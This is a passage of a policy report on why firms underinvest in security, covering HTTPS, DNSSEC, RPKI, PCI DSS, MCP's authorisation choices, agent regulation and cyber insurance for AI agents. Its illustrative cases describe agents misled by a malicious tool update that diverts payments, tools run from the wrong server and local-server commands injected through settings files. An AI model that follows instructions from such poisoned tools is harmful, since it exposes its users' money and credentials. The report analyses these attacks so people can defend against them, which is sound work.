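A moderate minimum security standard achieves about four-fifths of the possible saving, even though it is not the best level for any one firm. A minimum set to suit the riskiest developer loses most of that saving because the other three then spend too much on security. A regulator unsure of the right level should therefore probably start with a modest minimum and add stricter duties for firms at the centre of the network.

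### HTTPS

Firms may not adopt a security standard even if it is a good one. The internet's protocols provide the longest record of adoption. Their designers mostly left security out, and others have spent decades trying to add it.

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website so nobody in between can read or alter the traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols, published the standard in 2000. For years it was used mainly for financial transactions, where card industry rules required it. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS.

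A site that adopted HTTPS early protected its own visitors immediately, whatever other sites did, because browsers already supported it. The main obstacle was that the site's owner had to buy a certificate proving the site's identity and go through a notoriously difficult installation, while much of the harm from eavesdropping fell on visitors.

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in late 2015, issued free certificates and automated their installation. Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted pages, so sites without HTTPS risked losing visitors. And the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

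*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS's share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, depending on the type of device, and has barely moved since. On public websites alone, it was between 97% and just over 99% in 2025. The three changes overlapped, so these figures can't show how much each contributed. The federal mandate covered only a small part of the web, so its direct effect was probably smaller than that of the other two.

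Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for many of the last few per cent of visits that were still unencrypted, and found that for many of them switching "simply has not received attention". An attacker needs only one unencrypted visit. In October 2026, Chrome therefore began asking all its users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the old "Not Secure" label was too weak because people often failed to notice it, it never appeared on pages that redirected immediately, and it appeared only after the browser had exposed the user's data.

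Google could hardly have done this in 2015, when most visits were unencrypted and people would have seen warnings far more often. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for a site the user visits regularly, and in a trial of the new setting the median user saw less than one warning a week. The makers of popular AI assistants now face the same constraint Google faced in 2015. About 41% of live MCP servers require no login, so an assistant that blocked them all today would lose many useful tools. Its maker could label these servers at first and start blocking them as their share falls.

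### DNSSEC

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. An attacker who forges a DNS answer can send a visitor to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, which the IETF published in 2005, adds signatures to the answers. A domain's owner has to sign its entries, and the server that looks up names for the user, usually run by an internet provider, has to check the signatures.

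*Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, puts DNSSEC checking at 36% and signing at 7% in 2025. CircleID points out that only the 7% reflects what domain owners chose to do, though people often quote the 36% as the adoption rate. If people looked up signed names as often as unsigned ones, and providers that check had typical customers, DNSSEC would protect about 2.5% of lookups.

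An early adopter gained almost nothing alone, because a visitor is protected only if the domain's owner signs its name and the visitor's provider checks the signature. Even today, an owner who signs protects roughly a third of visitors. Signing also creates a risk for the owner, since a mistake in the keys can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose provider checks. Providers have doubts too, and some had turned checking off again, according to APNIC (2025).

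Financial incentives seem to have helped the adoption of DNSSEC in some places. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) reports that about 60% of Dutch .nl domains had it by early 2023, apparently because of incentives that included financial ones. At that time, owners had signed about 7 million .com names, a small fraction of the total. The Netherlands may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that money made the difference, but theory supports paying adopters when they bear the cost and others get most of the benefit.

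A newer remedy is automation, modelled on Let's Encrypt. A domain's operator publishes the new key under a signature that the directory already trusts, and the organisation above it in the directory picks up the change without anyone filling in a form. New guidelines recommend rejecting any change that would break the domain, and letting providers store a fresh entry for only 5 to 15 minutes so that an owner can quickly undo a mistake. Several national domains, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, already automate these updates. The .com domain has 159.4 million names, 42% of the world total. It can't follow without approval from ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, so a slow decision there can delay the remedy for tens of millions of owners.

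### RPKI

Internet providers and other large networks use a protocol called BGP to tell one another which addresses they can reach. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025) describes BGP's model as "trust by default", meaning that one network can falsely claim another's addresses and receive its traffic. RPKI, which the IETF published in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce them. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with that statement.

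NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* notes that signing alone achieves nothing unless other networks reject invalid routes. DNSSEC has a similar limitation, but internet traffic passes through a fairly small number of very large networks. Once many of those began rejecting invalid routes, everyone who had signed gained substantial protection at once. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network-monitoring company Kentik, finds that invalid routes now rarely spread to more than a third of the internet.

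APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of the world's routes are signed and valid, up about six percentage points in a year. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* puts the share of routes with any signature, valid or not, at 67.4% as of 29 June 2026. As the title suggests, signing does not prevent every kind of routing attack.

Part of the rise came from China, where coverage went from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026 after the national body that manages internet addresses published signed statements for the country's main carriers. A single statement grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025), in *ru-RPKI-ready*, found that just ten organisations could raise global coverage of the older type of internet address by 7%. They also found that 47% of the unsigned blocks of that type needed very little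 technical effort to sign, so the effort required can't fully explain the delay.

| | HTTPS | DNSSEC | RPKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2000 | 2005 | 2012 |
| Latest share | 97–99% of visits to public sites | 7% of domains signed; 36% checking | 60–67% of routes |
| Gain to a lone early adopter | Protects its own visitors | Almost none | Almost none |
| What changed the incentive | Free certificates, browser warnings, a federal mandate | Subsidies and automation, in some countries | Large networks rejecting invalid routes |

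The comparison suggests two questions about any control for agent links. The first is whether it protects the buyer's own customers without help from partners. Checking who owns an account before paying does this, but a signed Agent Card, like a signed domain name, is useful only if the agents that read it check the signature. The second is whether a few large firms can make the control worthwhile for everyone else. The makers of the most popular assistants probably can, since most tool developers want to reach those assistants' users.

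### The payment card standard

Unlike those protocols, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) came with regular inspections. The major card companies published it in December 2004 for any business that stores, processes or transmits card numbers. It requires firms to encrypt card data sent over public networks, limit who can see it, keep logs and test their systems. In most places it binds firms through contracts rather than law. The card companies can fine a shop's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. Outside assessors inspect the largest shops every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

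Twelve years after the standard was published, many firms still failed to keep up with it. Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses compliance, found that 55.4% of the organisations it examined in 2016 were fully compliant when it checked them between yearly certifications. By 2019 the share had dropped to 27.9%. The organisations were Verizon's own clients, so the figures may not hold for all businesses, but they show how often firms pass an inspection and then let their controls lapse.

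The evidence on breaches appears at first to be strong support for the claim that compliance prevents them. Verizon said in 2015 that in ten years of investigating card breaches, it had not found one victim that was fully compliant at the time of the breach. If 28% of firms complied and compliance made no difference, about 28 of every 100 victims should have been compliant.

The claim that compliant firms don't suffer breaches is almost impossible to disprove because of how investigators decide who was compliant. They arrive after a theft and look for the control that failed. They nearly always find one, since the thief got in somehow, and a single failure makes a firm non-compliant. Nobody examines firms that escaped a breach as closely. The retailer Target was certified compliant in September 2013. Two months later, thieves who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login began taking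 what came to 40 million card numbers. Saying afterwards that Target wasn't really compliant protects the standard's reputation.

Well-run firms may also be more likely to comply and harder to steal from, even if the standard itself adds no protection. A fairer test would compare similar shops that had to comply on different dates, as researchers did with the breach disclosure laws. Until someone does this convincingly, PCI DSS is good evidence that private contracts can spread a standard through a payment network, but we can't say with much confidence how many thefts that prevents.

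A yearly inspection would work even less well for agents than for shops, because agents' tools change so often. A certificate for the fare-search tool would be little evidence about the version that diverted the $420, unless the certificate applied to one exact version and expired when the next was released.

### MCP's choices

MCP shows how such decisions look while a protocol is still young. Its first version, in November 2024, had no standard way for a server to check what a program was entitled to do. The March 2025 version added one, based on OAuth, and made it optional. It relied on automatic registration, which suited a protocol meant to connect any agent to any tool. But this left each server's developer to handle registration safely, and many lacked the expertise. (This is the method behind the 96.6% flaw rate in one test.)

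In November 2025 the maintainers moved to a method in which a program identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its details. They kept automatic registration as a fallback, which was understandable, because removing it would have cut off users of older software whose developers had done nothing wrong. However, every server that still accepts the old method keeps its weakness, and the server's developer loses little by putting off the change. The history of HTTPS adoption suggests that a fallback needs an end date or a warning that grows more intrusive.

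The protocols leave other security decisions to developers. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) finds that MCP doesn't require software to verify who provides a tool before running it, so an agent connected to several servers may run a tool from the wrong one. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that neither MCP nor A2A defines a log that would reveal tampering. After the Lisbon booking, the travel developer could therefore edit its record of the false account number without breaking the protocol's rules.

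The sharpest dispute began in April 2026 and concerns servers that run on the user's machine. To start one, the host application (the program the user runs, such as a desktop assistant) reads a command from a settings file. MCP's official software kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it. The security company OX Security pointed out that an attacker who could influence the settings could run any program on the machine. Since developers build on the official kits, their products inherit the behaviour.

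One proposed remedy was to have host applications start only verified servers that come with a manifest, a file declaring what the server is. The argument for it is that one change in the shared kits would protect all users, including those whose host application comes from a careless developer. Currently, each user's safety depends on how careful their application's developer is.

Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy, so the host application's developer has to protect them, and the maintainers updated MCP's security policy to make this clear. That position has a reasonable basis, since the settings exist to tell the application which program to start, and only the application's developer knows whether they came from the user, a downloaded file or a web page. The remedy would also have stopped every existing local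 server from starting until its developer had published a manifest.

The better answer depends on costs that neither side has measured. Suppose protecting settings properly would cost $20,000 for each of 1,000 host applications, or $20 million in total. If 10,000 local servers could each publish a manifest for $500, the shared remedy would cost $5 million plus enforcement. With 100,000 servers it would cost $50 million, and leaving the job to host applications would be cheaper if their developers did it, but they might not. A developer has a fair incentive to do the work when its application harms only its own users, but credentials stolen from one machine can give access to accounts at many other firms.

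### Which standards will bind developers

The US government has chosen voluntary standards. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has promised guidelines to inform industry-led standards. The initiative's first main product was a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Comments were due by 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October NIST followed it with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November NIST released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

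None of this binds developers, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers demand. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood want to use that influence deliberately in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which campaigns for faster adoption of AI. They argue that the lack of standards is delaying sales of agents, especially to government. They point to the 2026 defence act, which directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and impose requirements on its contractors. They concede that the act sets no deadline and doesn't reach developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon, and they suggest that Congress could set a legal minimum for large AI developers.

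The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, already law, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have to design them securely, repair vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years, and take due care when they build in components from others. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to inform affected users. This also applies to products already on sale. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

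The duty to take care with components requires roughly what the travel developer failed to do. If the developer sold an agent that customers installed, with the fare-search tool built in, it would find it hard to defend accepting every update without reading it. But many agents run only on their developer's own servers, and the act generally covers such services only if they support a product that the same firm sells. The act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which again leaves out many free tools in registries.

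Private certification depends on what customers ask for. Many customers already want general security certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and in 2025 the start-up AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certificate specifically for AI agents.

| Scheme | Binding in December 2026? | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A specifications | No, and many security features are optional | Software may fail to connect |
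| NIST's initiative | No | Possibly lost sales |
| Pentagon framework | On contractors, once it has been written into rules | Lost contracts |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties yes; most others from December 2027 | Fines |
| Private certification | Only where a contract requires it | Lost customers |

### Does delay raise the cost?

Most of these schemes will take effect after developers have connected many thousands more servers. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a protocol which neglects security early builds up a deficit that becomes increasingly expensive to fix. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a change costs each server's owner $500, the total is $5 million for 10,000 servers and $50 million for 100,000, and more firms have to make the change together.

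But the losses that the change prevents may grow just as fast as its cost. If both rise tenfold, the change is as worthwhile as before, and the main drawback of waiting is the harm done in the meantime. The cost for each firm can also fall, as it did when Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated their installation. Together with browser warnings and the federal mandate, that helped HTTPS grow from under half of visits to nearly all in about five years, on a web far larger than in 2000. Waiting also gives standard-setters time to learn what works. If MCP had made automatic registration compulsory in March 2025, many more developers would have built on a method that the maintainers replaced eight months later. Prompt injection still has no reliable remedy that a standard could require.

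Bucknall and colleagues suggest assuming that agent protocols will face at least as much difficulty as the internet did. MCP's faster growth supports this, but its governance is evidence against it. Two lead maintainers hold final authority over MCP, whereas nobody could order the world's websites to adopt HTTPS. China's jump in RPKI coverage shows how fast a change can happen when a few organisations control it. But central control helps only if the people who hold it want the change, and in the dispute over local servers they declined to make it.

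Bucknall and colleagues also say they haven't measured any existing security deficit in MCP. They argue that the conditions for one are present and call for studies to find out whether it exists. Such a study would have to compare the cost of each repair with the losses it would prevent, so counting flawed servers wouldn't be enough. Without waiting for the results, maintainers could limit the cost of conversion by requiring the safer method for new servers at once and giving existing ones a deadline. If 90,000 servers joined under the new rule, only the first 10,000 would need converting, and the cost would stay at $5 million.

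## Using insurance to price and reduce the risk

A standard changes little unless someone checks that developers follow it, and an inspector who passes a careless developer usually loses nothing. But an insurer that covers the travel developer has to pay the claim if an attacker gets in through an unreviewed tool update, so it has good reason to find out in advance whether the developer reviews its updates.

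### How insurers can influence security

An insurer can inspect developers, charge less to those with good controls, and refuse to cover those that fall short. *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* (Kunreuther and Muermann, 2007) describes how the factory mutuals of 19th-century New England, which insured mills against fire, inspected factories before and after selling a policy, cancelled the policies of poor risks, and cut premiums for owners who took precautions. One covered only mills with automatic sprinklers. Another worked with lantern makers on safer designs, then told its policyholders to buy only from makers who met its specifications. An insurer could likewise require the travel developer to install only reviewed versions of the fare-search tool.

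Insurers also see more breaches than any one developer. A developer with a 2% yearly risk may go decades without a breach, but an insurer with 1,000 such customers will see about 20 a year. *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber* (2018) suggests that an insurer could combine its claims data with what it learned about each customer's defences to work out which defences reduce losses.

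The effect of insurance on security spending depends on the premium. In the four-developer example, going without the $60,000 control adds $40,000 a year to the travel developer's own losses. An insurer that covered those losses in full, and could see whether the developer had the control, would charge $40,000 a year more without it. The developer would still refuse the control, because paying $60,000 would save it only $40,000 in premiums, the same amount it would have saved in losses if uninsured. A fair premium, one equal to expected claims, therefore leaves the developer's incentive unchanged.

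### Hidden care and the other side of the link

If the insurer can't see whether the travel developer has the control, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the control saves the developer nothing. This is an example of moral hazard, in which an insured firm takes less care because someone else pays for its losses. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* proposes observing the firm's precautions and tying the premium to them, but the insurer may have to keep revising its methods of observation. That would be expensive when insuring agents, because their tools can change several times between renewals.

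An insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones may also lose the careful ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose the careful half of its customers have expected losses of $20,000 each and the careless half $60,000, so it charges everyone $40,000. If the careful firms will pay at most $30,000, they leave, and the premium has to rise to $60,000 for those who remain.

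Even an insurer with full information may ignore losses to developers connected to its customer. Kunreuther and Muermann note that an insurer normally pays for its own customer's loss, whoever caused it. The travel developer's insurer therefore gains nothing when the control saves the payments developer from paying a refund, unless that insurer also covers the payments developer or the travel developer's liability to others.

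In the four-developer example, the control saves the travel developer's insurer $40,000, plus $20,000 for each partner it also insures. If it insures one partner, it saves $60,000, just enough to fund a discount that covers the cost of the control. If it insures two, it saves $80,000 and has $20,000 left over. But a rival could then offer those partners a premium that reflects their reduced risk, and the first insurer would lose the income it needed to fund the discount.

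An insurer without rivals doesn't have this problem. Kunreuther and Muermann cite a 1996 study of building insurance in Switzerland, where 19 cantons had a state monopoly and seven had competing insurers. The monopolies charged 70% less for very similar cover, spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower damage rates. Prevention probably explains only part of the price gap, since a monopoly also saves on advertising and sales, and the two groups of cantons may have differed in other ways.

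### What the theory predicts

Kunreuther and Muermann's model has two identical firms. Either can reduce its chance of a breach, and a breach at one always spreads to the other. The insurer sees each firm's precautions and charges a fair premium for full cover. Suppose each firm starts with a 20% chance of a breach and would lose $1 million if breached. Reducing that chance by one percentage point costs $1,000, and the cost rises with the square of the reduction, so two points cost $4,000. The table shows the model's results for these invented numbers.

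| Arrangement | Chance of a breach starting at each firm | Each firm's spending on prevention | Each firm's total yearly cost, including expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, each firm chooses alone | 15.8% | $17,700 | $308,600 |
| Social optimum | 11.1% | $79,000 | $288,900 |
| At-fault cover | 10.5% | $89,800 | $289,200 |

Under at-fault cover, a firm is liable for the losses it passes on to others, and its insurer pays them. The firm then spends slightly too much on security, because it ignores the chance that its partner's breach would have caused the same loss anyway. In this example the excess is almost harmless. Insurers don't usually offer this kind of cover, partly because it is hard to prove where a breach began.

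Kunreuther and Muermann's other remedy is partial cover, with a deductible that makes the policyholder pay part of each loss. This gives the firm a reason to take more care, which also protects its partner. A regulator has to enforce the deductible, because otherwise any insurer could attract customers by offering full cover. The deductible also leaves the firm with some of the risk it bought insurance to avoid. They show that a deductible is worthwhile only if breaches are fairly unlikely and the cost of further prevention doesn't rise too steeply. With the numbers in the table, the cost rises too steeply, so the best deductible is zero.

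Bolot and Lelarge (2008), in *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security*, are more optimistic. They add insurance to the two-developer game in which protection cost 185 (in thousands of dollars). The insurer assumes the worst about each developer's partner, so it charges 100 to a developer with protection and 280 to one without. Protection therefore saves a developer 180 in premiums, which is less than it costs. Compulsory insurance at these prices makes security worse, because both developers will refuse protection, although without insurance each would have bought it once the other had.

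Bolot and Lelarge propose charging careless firms more for insurance and careful ones less. With a rebate of 10 and a surcharge of 10, the premium is 90 with protection and 290 without it. Protection therefore saves 200 in premiums and costs 185, so each developer buys it whatever the other does. This works even if insurance is voluntary. Once its partner has protection, a developer may drop the insurance, but it will still spend 185 on protection to avoid an expected loss of 200.

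If protection costs 220, the rebate and surcharge have to be larger, say 25 each. Insurance must also be compulsory, at least for developers that care only about average cost. Otherwise a developer with a protected partner would drop both insurance and protection and expect to lose only 200. The pricing scheme can therefore solve a coordination problem among willing buyers, but it can solve a prisoner's dilemma only if insurance is compulsory. La also objects that related work by the same two researchers shows that insurance can encourage protection only when there is no moral hazard, and doesn't explain how to deal with moral hazard in practice.

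Competition can also undo the surcharge, because a rival insurer can win careless customers by not charging it. Shetty and colleagues model competing insurers in *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*. When insurers can't observe security, no insurance market exists for most values of the model's parameters, and any market that exists covers only a small part of the damage and leaves the network less secure. When insurers can observe security perfectly and enforce it at no cost, they offer full cover, but the network is still usually less secure than it would be without insurance. Customers are still better off because they no longer bear the risk, so insurance could be popular even as security falls.

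The newest model allows for insurers that can't perfectly observe how much care firms take. *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (Cohen, He and Liu, 2026) studies a very large group of firms, each of which responds to the group's average level of care. ("Mean-field" refers to replacing thousands of separate interactions with one average.) The insurer offers to cover a share of losses and gives a discount based on a noisy assessment of each firm's care. Firms can accept or decline the policy.

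Cohen and colleagues' formulas imply that a policy covering 60% of losses takes away 60% of a firm's benefit from prevention, so it can make the firm more careful only if its discount returns more than 60 cents of each dollar spent on security. The policy they use to illustrate how firms respond covers 60% of losses but returns at most 10 cents per dollar to a typical firm, because the discount is 0.2 per unit of effort and each unit costs between 2 and 3.

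Cohen and colleagues find that fewer firms buy insurance as the assessment gets noisier, because their discount then depends more on luck. Slightly fewer buy it when risks are more interdependent, since uninsured firms still benefit from the effort of insured ones. In the model, the insurer chooses the policy that earns it the most and has no incentive to choose the one that is best for the whole network.

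These papers reach different conclusions mainly because they give insurers different powers. Bolot and Lelarge's insurer can see how well firms protect themselves and charge careless firms more than their expected claims. Shetty and colleagues' insurers can't charge more than expected claims, and sometimes can't see firms' protection either. The conclusions also differ because Kunreuther and Muermann measure security against the social optimum, whereas Shetty and colleagues measure it against a world without insurance. The survey *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) found that insurance gives firms no extra incentive to protect themselves in most of the models it covered, and that firms may buy it instead of security.

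### When losses arrive together

Correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause, can make it hard for an insurer to pay claims. Suppose an insurer covers 100 developers, each with a 2% chance of losing $5 million this year. Expected claims are $10 million, whether the developers' losses are unrelated or all come from a single fault in a shared model or tool. Suppose also that the insurer holds enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, and that investors want a 10% yearly return on that capital.

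| | Independent losses | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation of claims | $7 million | $70 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $30 million | $500 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $20 million | $490 million |
| Premium for each developer | $120,000 | $590,000 |

If the developers' losses have a common cause, the insurer faces a 98% chance of no claims and a 2% chance of $500 million in claims. Each developer would have to pay $590,000 for cover against an expected loss of $100,000, and few would. Insuring more developers doesn't help, because the standard deviation of losses stays at 700% of expected claims. If the losses were independent, going from 100 developers to 10,000 would reduce it from 70% to 7%.

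Real portfolios lie in between. If a tenth of each developer's risk came from the common cause, the standard deviation would be about $23 million, more than three times the figure for independent risks. The insurer could exclude the common cause and cover the other nine-tenths at a reasonable price. Developers would then have no insurance against the event most likely to hurt all of them at once, and the insurer would have no reason to help prevent it.

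### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses such as data theft and ransomware, has existed since the late 1990s and gives the best indication of what to expect from insuring AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the evidence. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents, and many of the others work for insurers, brokers or AI companies, so they have a stake in the paper's conclusions.

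Cyber insurers commonly ask for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), software that monitors each computer for signs of attack, and reliable backups. According to Trout and colleagues, firms that show excellent security can get discounts of up to 25%. A 25% discount would pay for a $60,000 security control only if the developer's premium was at least $240,000, so the threat of losing coverage is probably the stronger incentive for small developers.

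Insurers were slow to use that threat. While premiums were low and insurers were competing for customers, an insurer that insisted on strict controls risked losing business. Insurers' ransomware losses then surged in 2020 and 2021, and premiums rose abruptly. Multi-factor authentication has since become an agreed minimum. Trout and colleagues think that adopting minimum requirements earlier might have reduced those losses.

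These demands may reduce claims. Trout and colleagues compare the loss ratios (claims and related legal costs as a share of premiums) of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, and report that the best-performing quarter of insurers had ratios 29% below the market on average. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks increased. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that selecting customers better and helping them with security led to fewer and smaller claims.

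This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison sorts insurers by their results. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for the best five would be about 60 points lower than for the worst five. A year of large, scattered claims would widen the gap without any difference in skill. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more for the same risk. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers led every year, or if their customers had fewer breaches than similar firms insured elsewhere.

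In a survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues also cite, insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the whole economy rose by 250%. If both had started at the same level, the insured firms' losses would have ended at about half those of the whole economy. But firms that buy insurance may already be better run, and insurers turn away some of the worst risks, so the insured group would probably look safer even if insurance changed nobody's behaviour.

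The same problem affects evidence about particular controls, as it did evidence about the payment card standard, because well-run firms are more likely to have those controls. Insurers' records also omit the firms they rejected, and some customers answer security questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. A better test would follow firms whose insurer began to demand a control at renewal and compare them with similar firms whose insurer didn't. Outsiders can rarely do this because insurers have mostly kept their claims data to themselves. In 2021, large insurers formed a company to pool this data, but its analysis goes to members.

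Insurance can also encourage attackers, who may demand a larger ransom if they know that an insurer will pay. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance reduces harm.

Much of the loss remains uninsured. Trout and colleagues report that cyber policies pay for only 28% of an insured firm's losses in an average breach, and that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of losses across the economy. They also put total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, which can't be right if insurers with about $16 billion in yearly premiums cover even 1% of them. Incomplete coverage limits the insurer's influence, but it also limits moral hazard, because a developer that pays most of its own losses still has a reason to avoid them.

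### Cover for AI agents in 2026

Most insurance coverage of AI agents is unintentional. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was in policies that never mention AI, such as cyber and professional liability policies. Insurers can't charge for a risk they haven't noticed, so a developer that poorly secures its agents' connections to other agents pays the same premium as one that secures them well.

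Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses for this in January 2026. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own versions, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can produce content such as text or code, so it does not distinguish between the risks of a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that sends payments.

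An exclusion makes the developer bear its own losses again, which restores its incentive to prevent them. It does not address partners' losses, and it may leave partners worse off if the developer can no longer afford to compensate them.

A few specialist insurers now sell cover that names AI, as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Separate policies had limits of up to $50 million by July 2026. They are expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow, and insurers commonly exclude large-scale outages at the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues recommend a broader exclusion for any loss caused by a fault in such a model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of business use, so such a fault is the common cause in the 100-developer example.

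Such an exclusion could be hard to apply to a chain of agents. If the payments developer claimed for diverted payments in the Lisbon booking, its insurer might argue that the exclusion applied because the assistant's model should have noticed the changed account number. But the travel developer's failure to review its tool would explain the loss equally well. Settling the dispute would require logs from several firms, and perhaps rerunning the same requests through the model to see whether it repeated the mistake.

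Insurers can use audits to judge a developer before they cover it. Trout and colleagues compare four sets of standards. ISO 42001 and NIST's risk management framework give general principles, while AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI prescribe detailed controls. They report that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in tests, which AIUC repeats every quarter, but their group includes AIUC staff. Quarterly testing avoids some of the weakness of a yearly inspection. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the suppliers of models and cloud computing, so insurers can learn little from a certificate about the largest source of correlated losses.

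### The *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposal

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer large businesses billions of dollars in cover for AI agents by 2030, at least 20 times the current limit. They want insurers to share data on incidents, agree on policy wording and minimum controls, and study failures that spread between agents. They estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide research such failures full-time.

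Their most original idea is a way to price insurance for agents that change every few months, which makes past claims a poor guide. Insurers would estimate the chance of a loss from tests of the current system, and its likely size from deliberate attempts to break that system. Model suppliers would tell insurers how much each customer used their models, which tools its agents called and which safeguards it had turned off. Insurers could then change premiums during the year, and might notice a new link between agents before it caused a loss.

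This would reduce the problem of hidden care, but a test of one developer's agent shows little about the tools and partners it will use later. The travel agent could pass every test in March and install the malicious fare-search tool in April. Relying on model suppliers for data also creates a conflict of interest. If policies exclude losses caused by a faulty model, the supplier would be providing evidence about whether its own product was to blame.

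The proposal depends heavily on competing insurers cooperating in a way that Trout and colleagues admit is unusual. Shared data and research help every insurer, including those that don't pay for them, so insurers may underinvest in them for the same reason that developers underinvest in securing links. Trout and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to disclose severe incidents, and that reinsurers, which insure the insurers, demand minimum controls. Cyber insurers pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which probably gives reinsurers enough influence to do this.

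AIUC's estimate of the economic benefit deserves little weight because it depends on an assumed effect of insurance that nobody measured. AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. To get this figure, it took an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI would add 5.4% to output, assumed that insurance could move the country's AI-readiness score between 0.71 and 0.79, and scaled the forecast in proportion.

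The historical examples are better evidence that insurers can improve safety, although they differ from agent security in an important way. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled claims to work out which practices were dangerous, and the insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted safer ones. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training probably contributed too, but the pooled claims let doctors learn from accidents that were too rare for any one hospital to understand alone.

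Thieves adapt to precautions in a way that anaesthetic accidents don't. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. This is a serious limitation here because criminals were responsible for the Drift theft and for the false account number in the Lisbon booking. Insurers' experience is likely to be more useful against mistakes that stay the same from year to year, such as keys that never expire or agents with far more access than they need.

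## Choosing who carries the duty and how to combine the remedies

Insurance, liability and standards each leave gaps, so the choice of remedy should start from the reason a developer spends too little.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

An assessor should examine one control on one link at a time, and first check that it would prevent more in losses than it costs. If it would, the assessor should then find out whether the developer would buy it once all its partners had it. A developer that would buy it then faces a coordination failure. One that would still refuse, but would buy the control if it had to pay for every loss it caused, is imposing an external cost. The travel developer, which refuses its $60,000 control whatever its partners do, is in this position.

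A remedy for an external cost also has to suit the firm's circumstances. Another developer may be able to help with the security work at lower cost. Victims may be unable to trace the loss to its source, or the firm may be unable to pay for it. A single fault may hit many firms at once.

| Diagnosis | Remedy that acts on the cause | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | Promises that take effect once enough partners have signed; subsidies for firms that others would follow | The partners have invested and the developer still hasn't |
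| Pure external cost | Liability, a charge, or a condition for connecting | Developers pay the charge or produce paperwork, and partners' losses don't fall |
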